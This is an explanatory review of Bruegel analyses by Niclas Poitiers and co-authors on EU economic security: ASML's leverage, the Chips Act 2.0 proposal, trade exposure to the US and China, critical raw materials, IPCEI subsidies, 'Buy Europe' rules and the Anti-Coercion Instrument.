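A country is indispensable only while others have no substitute, and using a chokepoint gives them a reason to develop one. Poitiers and Weil observed in 2021 that American restrictions were pushing Beijing to invest in its own industry. China had wanted domestic production to meet 40 percent of its chip demand by 2020, but had reached only 16 percent in 2019. Its investment has since grown enormously, although ASML still had its monopoly in May 2026. Poitiers and Schenk do not estimate how long ASML's lead will last, so their strategy depends on continued spending on research to maintain it.

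American influence over the Netherlands is a more immediate weakness. Washington began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to limit ASML's sales to China. In 2021 the Dutch allowed ASML to sell some equipment to SMIC, China's leading foundry, but not the most advanced machines. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would prohibit ASML from selling any lithography systems to China, which accounted for 33 percent of the company's sales in 2025. If American law can stop those sales directly, the United States no longer needs Dutch consent, and Europe loses the influence it was supposed to gain from that consent.

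Europe would also lose leverage over China, because it cannot threaten to withhold machines that it has already stopped selling. The Nexperia dispute suggests that this leverage was limited even before any such ban. The Dutch government backed down even though the Netherlands had ASML. Packaged chips were running out within weeks, whereas withholding lithography machines would have hurt China much more slowly, which made the threat less useful in a crisis.

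In June 2026 SEMI Europe reported that the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. Membership may give Europe more influence over American policy, or it may tie Dutch decisions more closely to those of the US government.

Poitiers and Schenk want European governments to face such pressure together. If the EU decided on export controls, China or the United States could not single out one member state, and all members would share the losses from retaliation. But national governments hold the necessary intelligence, so Poitiers and Schenk suggest a compromise modelled on the EU's investment-screening rules. Member states would still make the decisions, but they would share information and the Commission would give opinions.

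In 2021 Poitiers and Weil called for more centralised decisions on investment screening and technology transfers. Schenk, writing alone in 2026, also goes further than the joint analysis by favouring pooled export controls at EU level. The joint analysis's compromise is easier to adopt but would solve less of the problem, because the Dutch government would still grant or refuse ASML's licences and foreign governments would still know whom to press.

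### The proposal for Chips Act 2.0

The Commission published its proposal on 3 June 2026, three weeks after the analysis by Poitiers and Schenk. The Commission followed some of their advice but rejected the most important part.

| Advice from Poitiers and his co-authors | Commission proposal |
|---|---|
| Do not pursue self-sufficiency in leading-edge chips | Top priority for a plant that makes leading-edge AI chips, with pilot production possible in 2030–2033 |
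| Support inputs and design as well as fabs | First-of-a-kind status also for materials, equipment, packaging and some design |
| Map the supply chain in detail | A platform on which companies share aggregated supply data |
| Be cautious about procurement rules | Public buyers may consider security of supply as well as price in essential services and critical infrastructure |
| Coordinate export controls | Consistency with existing EU export-control rules |

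The overlap does not prove that the Commission took the ideas from Bruegel. All 27 governments had already named indispensability as a goal in September 2025, and the Commission had sent its impact assessment for internal review in March 2026. The Commission's *Proposal for the Chips Act 2.0* (2026) promises both to keep Europe "an indispensable player" and to build cutting-edge capacity. Poitiers and Schenk see those aims as competing for the same scarce money.

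The European Commission's internal reviewers also had doubts about its targets. According to the Commission's *European Chips Act 2.0* (2026), its Regulatory Scrutiny Board allowed the work to proceed but asked for evidence to support the objectives for each type of chip and a justification for the assumptions behind them. Poitiers and Weil had made a similar complaint about the first act.

Chip design, their preferred field in 2021, is receiving more support. In November 2026, Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026) reported on new funding for design start-ups. The €525 million is small compared with the cost of a leading-edge fab, but design needs much less capital. Larger commitments depend on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which is still under negotiation. In *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026), the European Semiconductor Industry Association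 (ESIA) asks for money reserved for semiconductors.

The proposal still needs approval from both the Parliament and the Council before it can replace the 2023 act. It went to the Parliament's industry committee, according to European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), and national ministers debated it on 24 September, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council* (2026). On 2 December the European Committee of the Regions, the EU's advisory assembly of local and regional authorities, adopted an opinion calling for faster procedures and less administrative work for companies, according to its *Chips Act 2.0*.

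## Economic security and dependence on China and the United States

Poitiers's advice on chips is part of a wider argument about economic pressure between states, which he and García Bercero set out in *From strategy to doctrine* on 2 December 2025. When the European Commission published its first economic security strategy in 2023, the EU and the United States were responding together to China's dominance of several manufacturing sectors. The second Trump administration has shown little interest in such coordination and has threatened the EU with economic measures of its own, so the EU's policy now has to cover US pressure as well.

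García Bercero and Poitiers want to de-risk relations with both countries, which means reducing selected dependencies while continuing to trade. Most dependencies would take years to reduce, so the EU also needs a way to deter threats in the meantime.

### Four kinds of exposure

The brief begins with imports, because a government that controls a crucial input can threaten to withhold it. Economists broadly agree that Europe should reduce this risk for a short list of goods: semiconductors, batteries, critical raw materials and some pharmaceuticals. Most of these dependencies are on China. García Bercero and Poitiers add American weapons and the American liquefied gas that Europe has bought since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Europe can look for other gas suppliers, but for weapons it may do better to produce more itself or buy from close allies such as Canada.

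Exports create a different weakness, since a large buyer can close its market. While the EU was preparing duties on Chinese electric cars in 2024, China threatened sales of Spanish pork and French cognac, which matter little to the European economy but a good deal to the governments that vote on EU measures. The EU imposed the duties anyway. China can also put pressure on a country through the firms that buy its parts. After Lithuania allowed a Taiwanese representative office to open, China threatened to restrict imports of European cars containing Lithuanian parts.

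García Bercero and Poitiers see the strongest case for industrial policy in foundational technologies, which could reshape whole industries. Leading in these technologies makes Europe indispensable to others, as ASML does in chipmaking. But a lead can disappear, and they note that Europe once dominated clean-technology research before it fell behind China.

Their last category, finance and digital services, almost entirely concerns the United States. The first Trump administration pressed Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, to disconnect Iranian banks. Washington has some reason for restraint, because the dollar's role depends on foreign trust in the American financial system. Europe also relies on American cloud services and satellites, and often the only alternatives are Chinese. After the EU fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, Trump threatened tariffs.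 García Bercero and Poitiers do not estimate what a loss of access would cost. They ask the EU to start formal risk assessments of its digital and financial infrastructure, and note that the 2023 strategy did not cover finance.

### Where European exports go

Two months earlier, in *European exports in geopolitical storms*, Poitiers, Barata da Rocha and Boivin (2025) had used OECD data on trade in value added to measure Europe's exposure as an exporter. Ordinary trade statistics count the full price of a good every time it crosses a border. Value-added data show how much of the price each country earned and where the final buyer lives. If a Mexican factory puts a German gearbox into a car for a customer in Texas, the gearbox counts as German value added consumed in the United States.

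The EU accounted for 17.62 percent of all the value added that countries produced for consumers abroad. American consumers bought 3.51 percentage points of this and Chinese consumers 1.88, so the two countries' share of the EU total was

(3.51 + 1.88) ÷ 17.62 ≈ 31 percent.

Other high-income countries together bought slightly more, at 5.41 points. The United States and China also accounted for only a small part of the growth in EU exports, and of the declines in bad years. Poitiers and his co-authors conclude that trade policy should focus on the remaining 70 percent or so. EU trade agreements already cover 74 percent of trade with partners other than the United States and China, and they recommend deepening these agreements and adding new ones with India and Mercosur, a South American trade bloc.

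A manageable loss for Europe as a whole could still be severe in some places. To find them, the three economists built an index for each region *r*:

*E*ᵣ = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ × *l*ᵢᵣ

Here *v*ᵢ is the value added that industry *i* exports to the United States, as a share of total national value added, and *l*ᵢᵣ is the industry's share of employment in the region. A region scores high if many of its people work in industries that sell heavily to American buyers. Northern Italy scores high because of machinery and cars, and Ireland because of pharmaceuticals. On a similar index for Chinese goods that American tariffs might divert to Europe, the high-scoring regions are mainly in Germany.

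The series on final demand stops in 2020, before the latest tariffs, so it is better evidence of past sources of growth than of future ones. Other markets are also exposed to the United States and China. The paper warns that American and Chinese retrenchment could slow growth worldwide, which would reduce demand for European goods in third countries too.

### Why trade data cannot identify a critical dependency

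Dependence on imports is harder to assess. Customs data can show that Europe buys most of a product from one country, but not whether manufacturers could use another material or wait six months for a new supplier. García Bercero and Poitiers add that re-exports and complex supply chains make the ultimate source hard to trace, and that the list of products Europe depends on keeps changing.

The value of imports is also a poor guide to dependence. In 2010 China stopped exporting rare earths to Japan during a dispute over detained fishermen. Japan imported only about $154 million worth of rare earths, but the ban threatened several industries, and Japan released the fishermen.

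García Bercero and Poitiers therefore want officials to ask companies where the bottlenecks are, especially for inputs several stages up the chain. Companies do know this best, but one that hopes for a subsidy has a reason to call its own product critical. Their test for choosing between industrial policy and foreign partnerships has four steps:

1. Identify the dependencies and technologies that pose the greatest economic risk.
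2. Assess whether the EU could produce more itself, or gain or keep a technological lead.
3. Choose the most effective tools for doing so.
4. Develop partnerships that diversify foreign supply.

They prejudge the last step by describing diversification abroad as the most cost-effective way to reduce vulnerability. The earlier steps ought to establish whether that is true of a particular product.

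### The test applied to raw materials

In 2023, Poitiers and Marie Le Mouel wrote about the EU's dependence on imported critical raw materials in Bruegel's *Why Europe’s critical raw materials strategy has to be international*. The European Commission listed 34 such materials. For eight of them, a single country supplied more than 65 percent of EU imports, and for five of those eight, that country was China.

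Refining is more concentrated in China than mining is. Australia sends 94 percent of its lithium minerals to China for refining. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines 75 percent of the world's cobalt and exports 99 percent of it to China. China's share of rare-earth mining fell from 98 percent in 2010 to 66 percent in 2022, but the country still had 87 percent of refining capacity.

Le Mouel and Poitiers point out that most of these minerals reach Europe inside manufactured goods. In 2021 the EU's imports of permanent magnets, which electric motors need, were worth 12 times its imports of all rare earths, and its imports of lithium batteries were worth 75 times its imports of lithium. European wages are too high for many of the early, low-value stages of production. Their main argument for securing supply abroad as well as at home is that a new mine in Europe would not reduce the EU's dependence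 on the minerals in Chinese batteries.

Trade agreements can open markets to European investors and discourage export bans, but they offer little incentive to change suppliers, because the EU's average tariff on base metals is already just 3.6 percent. Le Mouel and Poitiers prefer public investment and export credits for mines and, above all, refineries in other countries. They treat aluminium as the example to follow, since the EU buys it from at least 18 countries, none of which supplies more than 16 percent.

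The EU has since done some of both. According to S&P Global, the Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024 sets targets of 10 percent for domestic mining, 40 percent for processing and 25 percent for recycling, and aims for no more than 65 percent of any strategic material to come from one outside country. The Commission then chose 47 projects inside the EU and 13 outside it or in overseas territories, as Agence Europe reports in *Critical raw materials; European Commission announces thirteen strategic projects in third countries*. In May 2026, however, Commission officials admitted that the projects were struggling to find finance and long-term buyers, as Pandiello (2026) reports in *EU critical-minerals projects still face financing gap, officials say*. A refinery in Zambia needs customers as much as one in Germany does, and either may have to compete with cheaper Chinese metal.

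A second plan, RESourceEU, addresses this more directly. According to ECFR's *Understanding the EU’s new economic security playbook*, it includes €3 billion of EU funding within a year, joint purchasing, stockpiles and possibly a price floor for non-Chinese supply. A later Bruegel brief, whose authors thank Poitiers for his suggestions, advises caution about American-led price floors and favours off-take agreements, in which a buyer commits to future purchases.

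### Subsidies through IPCEIs

An Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI) is a large cross-border industrial project that EU governments may subsidise under special rules. According to the European Commission's *IPCEI Candidates in the Design Support Hub*, governments propose a candidate. Once enough of them have endorsed it, they settle its scope, select companies in their own countries and submit the project to the Commission for assessment. At least four countries must take part. The aid may cover only the "funding gap", the part of the cost that private investors would not bear.

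Poitiers and Weil criticised this framework in *Opaque and ill-defined*, published by Bruegel in January 2022. They found no public record of how projects begin. The Commission had approved three research and innovation projects but published only one of the decisions, without the calculation of the funding gap, so outsiders could not check whether some of the world's richest companies needed the money. Fourteen EU countries had never taken part, and one company, STMicroelectronics, was due to receive 35 to 46 percent of the microelectronics budget. Germany offered Tesla €1.1 billion for a factory, but Tesla built it anyway and then withdrew its application. Poitiers and Weil called for prompt publication, a role for outsiders such as the European Parliament, and strict definitions of what qualifies.

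Schmitz, Seidl and Wuttke (2024), in *The Costs of Conditionality*, describe almost the reverse problem, with conditions so demanding that suitable companies drop out. They counted ten approved projects with €37.2 billion of state aid. A project can take four to five years from first idea to payment, and an executive at one chip company put the cost of taking part at €700,000 to €800,000. They attribute Tesla's withdrawal to the rule that projects must go beyond the best technology in the world.

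Both criticisms can be right, because a procedure can be exhausting for applicants and still leave the public knowing very little. The remedies are harder to combine, since Schmitz and colleagues want lighter checks at the start and a willingness to recover excess aid later, while stricter definitions could slow the first stage further. Publishing the decisions, the strongest of the 2022 proposals, would burden applicants much less. By 2025 García Bercero and Poitiers were also calling the process onerous. They cite Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that went bankrupt despite IPCEI subsidies, and argue that haggling between governments and large companies favours established industries over the fields where Europe depends on imports.

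The case for IPCEIs is largely financial. The Commission has little money of its own, and as little as 12 percent of approved state aid serves its strategic priorities, according to the European Policy Centre's *Making IPCEIs a new vanguard for EU industrial policy*. IPCEIs could direct national funds to common goals without a larger EU budget, which would be harder to agree on. The first microelectronics project supported pilot lines that companies later extended to mass production. Governments evidently still find the tool useful, as 13 of them endorsed an IPCEI for critical raw materials in May 2026. García Bercero and Poitiers think IPCEIs are poorly suited to this kind of field.

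### The dispute over "Buy Europe"

"Buy Europe" rules reserve public contracts or consumer subsidies for goods with a minimum European content. The Commission planned to introduce such preferences for strategic sectors and to strengthen European industry and supply chains through an Industrial Accelerator Act, according to Bruegel's *What can Europe do to mitigate economic security risks?* (2025).

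García Bercero and Poitiers object that such rules would break the EU's international commitments and shut out the partners it needs for diversification. They also consider the rules unnecessary against China, which has not joined the WTO's agreement on public procurement. They prefer the "resilience criteria" in the EU's Net-Zero Industry Act, which require public buyers to diversify when one supplier provides more than half of the EU's imports of a technology. This threshold is simple to apply, but it relies on the kind of trade data whose limits they describe.

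The Centre for European Reform defends a preference for European goods in *How to build and fund a better EU green industrial policy*. The paper argues that it is essential to steer demand towards European clean technology, and that Europe should not let subsidised Chinese producers benefit from consumer incentives funded by European taxpayers.

The two sides differ mainly about the goal. Under resilience criteria, a city could replace Chinese batteries with Korean ones. This would meet the security aim by reducing dependence on China, but it would bring no orders to a European factory. Supporters of "Buy Europe" have to show that the factory is worth the higher price and the dispute with Korea. García Bercero and Poitiers rely on the claim that resilience criteria will "often" be sufficient, but do not estimate how often. The title of Bruegel's *‘Made with Europe’ not ‘Made in Europe’ should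 guide EU industrial policy* summarises the alternative to "Buy Europe".

### When to retaliate

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 regulation, lets the EU retaliate when another state uses economic pressure to influence EU decisions. The Commission decides whether to examine a case. National ministers in the Council must then determine, by a qualified majority that includes at least 15 of the 27 governments, that coercion is taking place. If talks with the other state fail, the Commission can choose from a broad range of proportionate countermeasures.

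The EU had never used the instrument when the brief appeared, although García Bercero and Poitiers think that Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs and China's response to the duties on electric cars could both have qualified. They argue that the EU should not treat it only as a last resort, because it permits limited, targeted responses and because a threat deters only if others expect the EU to carry it out. They also argue that governments should agree in advance how to answer pressure over digital rules or raw materials. To do so, the EU needs to know its reverse dependencies, meaning other countries' reliance on things it controls. Withholding one of these may hurt more than a tariff, which exporters can absorb or avoid by selling elsewhere.

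Governments that fear escalation can reasonably answer that the other side can retaliate too, and that the costs will fall on a few countries. On 5 November 2026 Beijing was already threatening to respond to a trade "kill-switch" that the EU had only discussed, according to Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026). These governments can also point out that negotiation has produced results, such as China's agreement in October 2026 to cap its exports of hybrid cars to Europe. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, credit the talks but add that they worked because Europe had credible leverage.

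The voting rule reinforces this caution. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, by Lukas Schaupp, covers 27 episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest affected only seven countries, and 12 members do not appear in any, so a majority always depends on governments that were not the target. García Bercero and Poitiers remark that threats against individual members work better where the EU needs a majority in favour of acting, yet the instrument they want the EU to use more readily requires such a majority. Schaupp would let the Commission determine that coercion exists and leave governments in control of the response. That would speed up the first stage, but governments would have the same fears when they had to approve countermeasures. He also wants the EU to compensate the countries that suffer most, which deals with the cause of the hesitation.

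### The Commission's plan and the events of 2026

The Commission published its new approach to economic security on 3 December 2025, the day after the brief. China topped its list of threats, according to Corlin (2025) in *EU Commission sharpens its economic doctrine to counter foreign threats*. Bruegel compared the two texts five days later in a newsletter that promotes the brief, so the comparison is not an independent review.

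| Recommendation in the brief | Commission's plan, in Bruegel's assessment |
|---|---|
| Reduce dependence in raw materials, digital services and finance | An initiative on raw materials, but no policies yet for digital and financial risks |
| Identify reverse dependencies and prepare the Anti-Coercion Instrument | Little on either |
| Avoid rules that penalise trade partners | European preference in strategic sectors, with unclear consistency with treaties |
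| Create a Council working group on economic security | Useful ideas on governance, but not this one |
| Give priority to supply-chain cooperation with the CPTPP, a mainly Pacific trade pact | Falls short of this |

*What the EU's Updated Economic Security Doctrine Still Lacks*, from IEP@BU at Bocconi University in Milan, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds the Commission's diagnosis largely convincing but says the plan only partially meets its objectives, and it cites García Bercero and Poitiers on the need to combine slow de-risking with a quick response to threats. A working group would not remove the underlying difficulty, which SIEPS's *Governing Economic Security* attributes to 27 governments all wanting to keep control of security.

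Policy has since moved towards the brief's position on diversification. The Commission is preparing an instrument that would change companies' incentives to buy from a single country. Zurstrassen and Schaupp explain that it could formally apply to all countries but select products by import concentration and security risk. The Commission plans to present it in December 2026, along with a solidarity mechanism for members under economic pressure, according to GTPO. On 30 November trade ministers discussed economic security and relations with the CPTPP countries, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026).

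The EU is also restricting more trade, which García Bercero and Poitiers would rather avoid where research, investment or trade agreements would work instead. On 24 November the Commission imposed provisional quotas on imports of certain hybrid cars, according to EUbusiness' *Commission imposes provisional import quotas on hybrid cars* (2026). EUalive's *U.S. proposes new Section 301 tariffs on EU and 13 other partners* reports that the United States has proposed further tariffs, this time over manufacturing overcapacity. European exports grew despite the 2025 tariffs, and Bruegel attributes the strength of world trade that year to diversification, much as Poitiers and his co-authors had expected.
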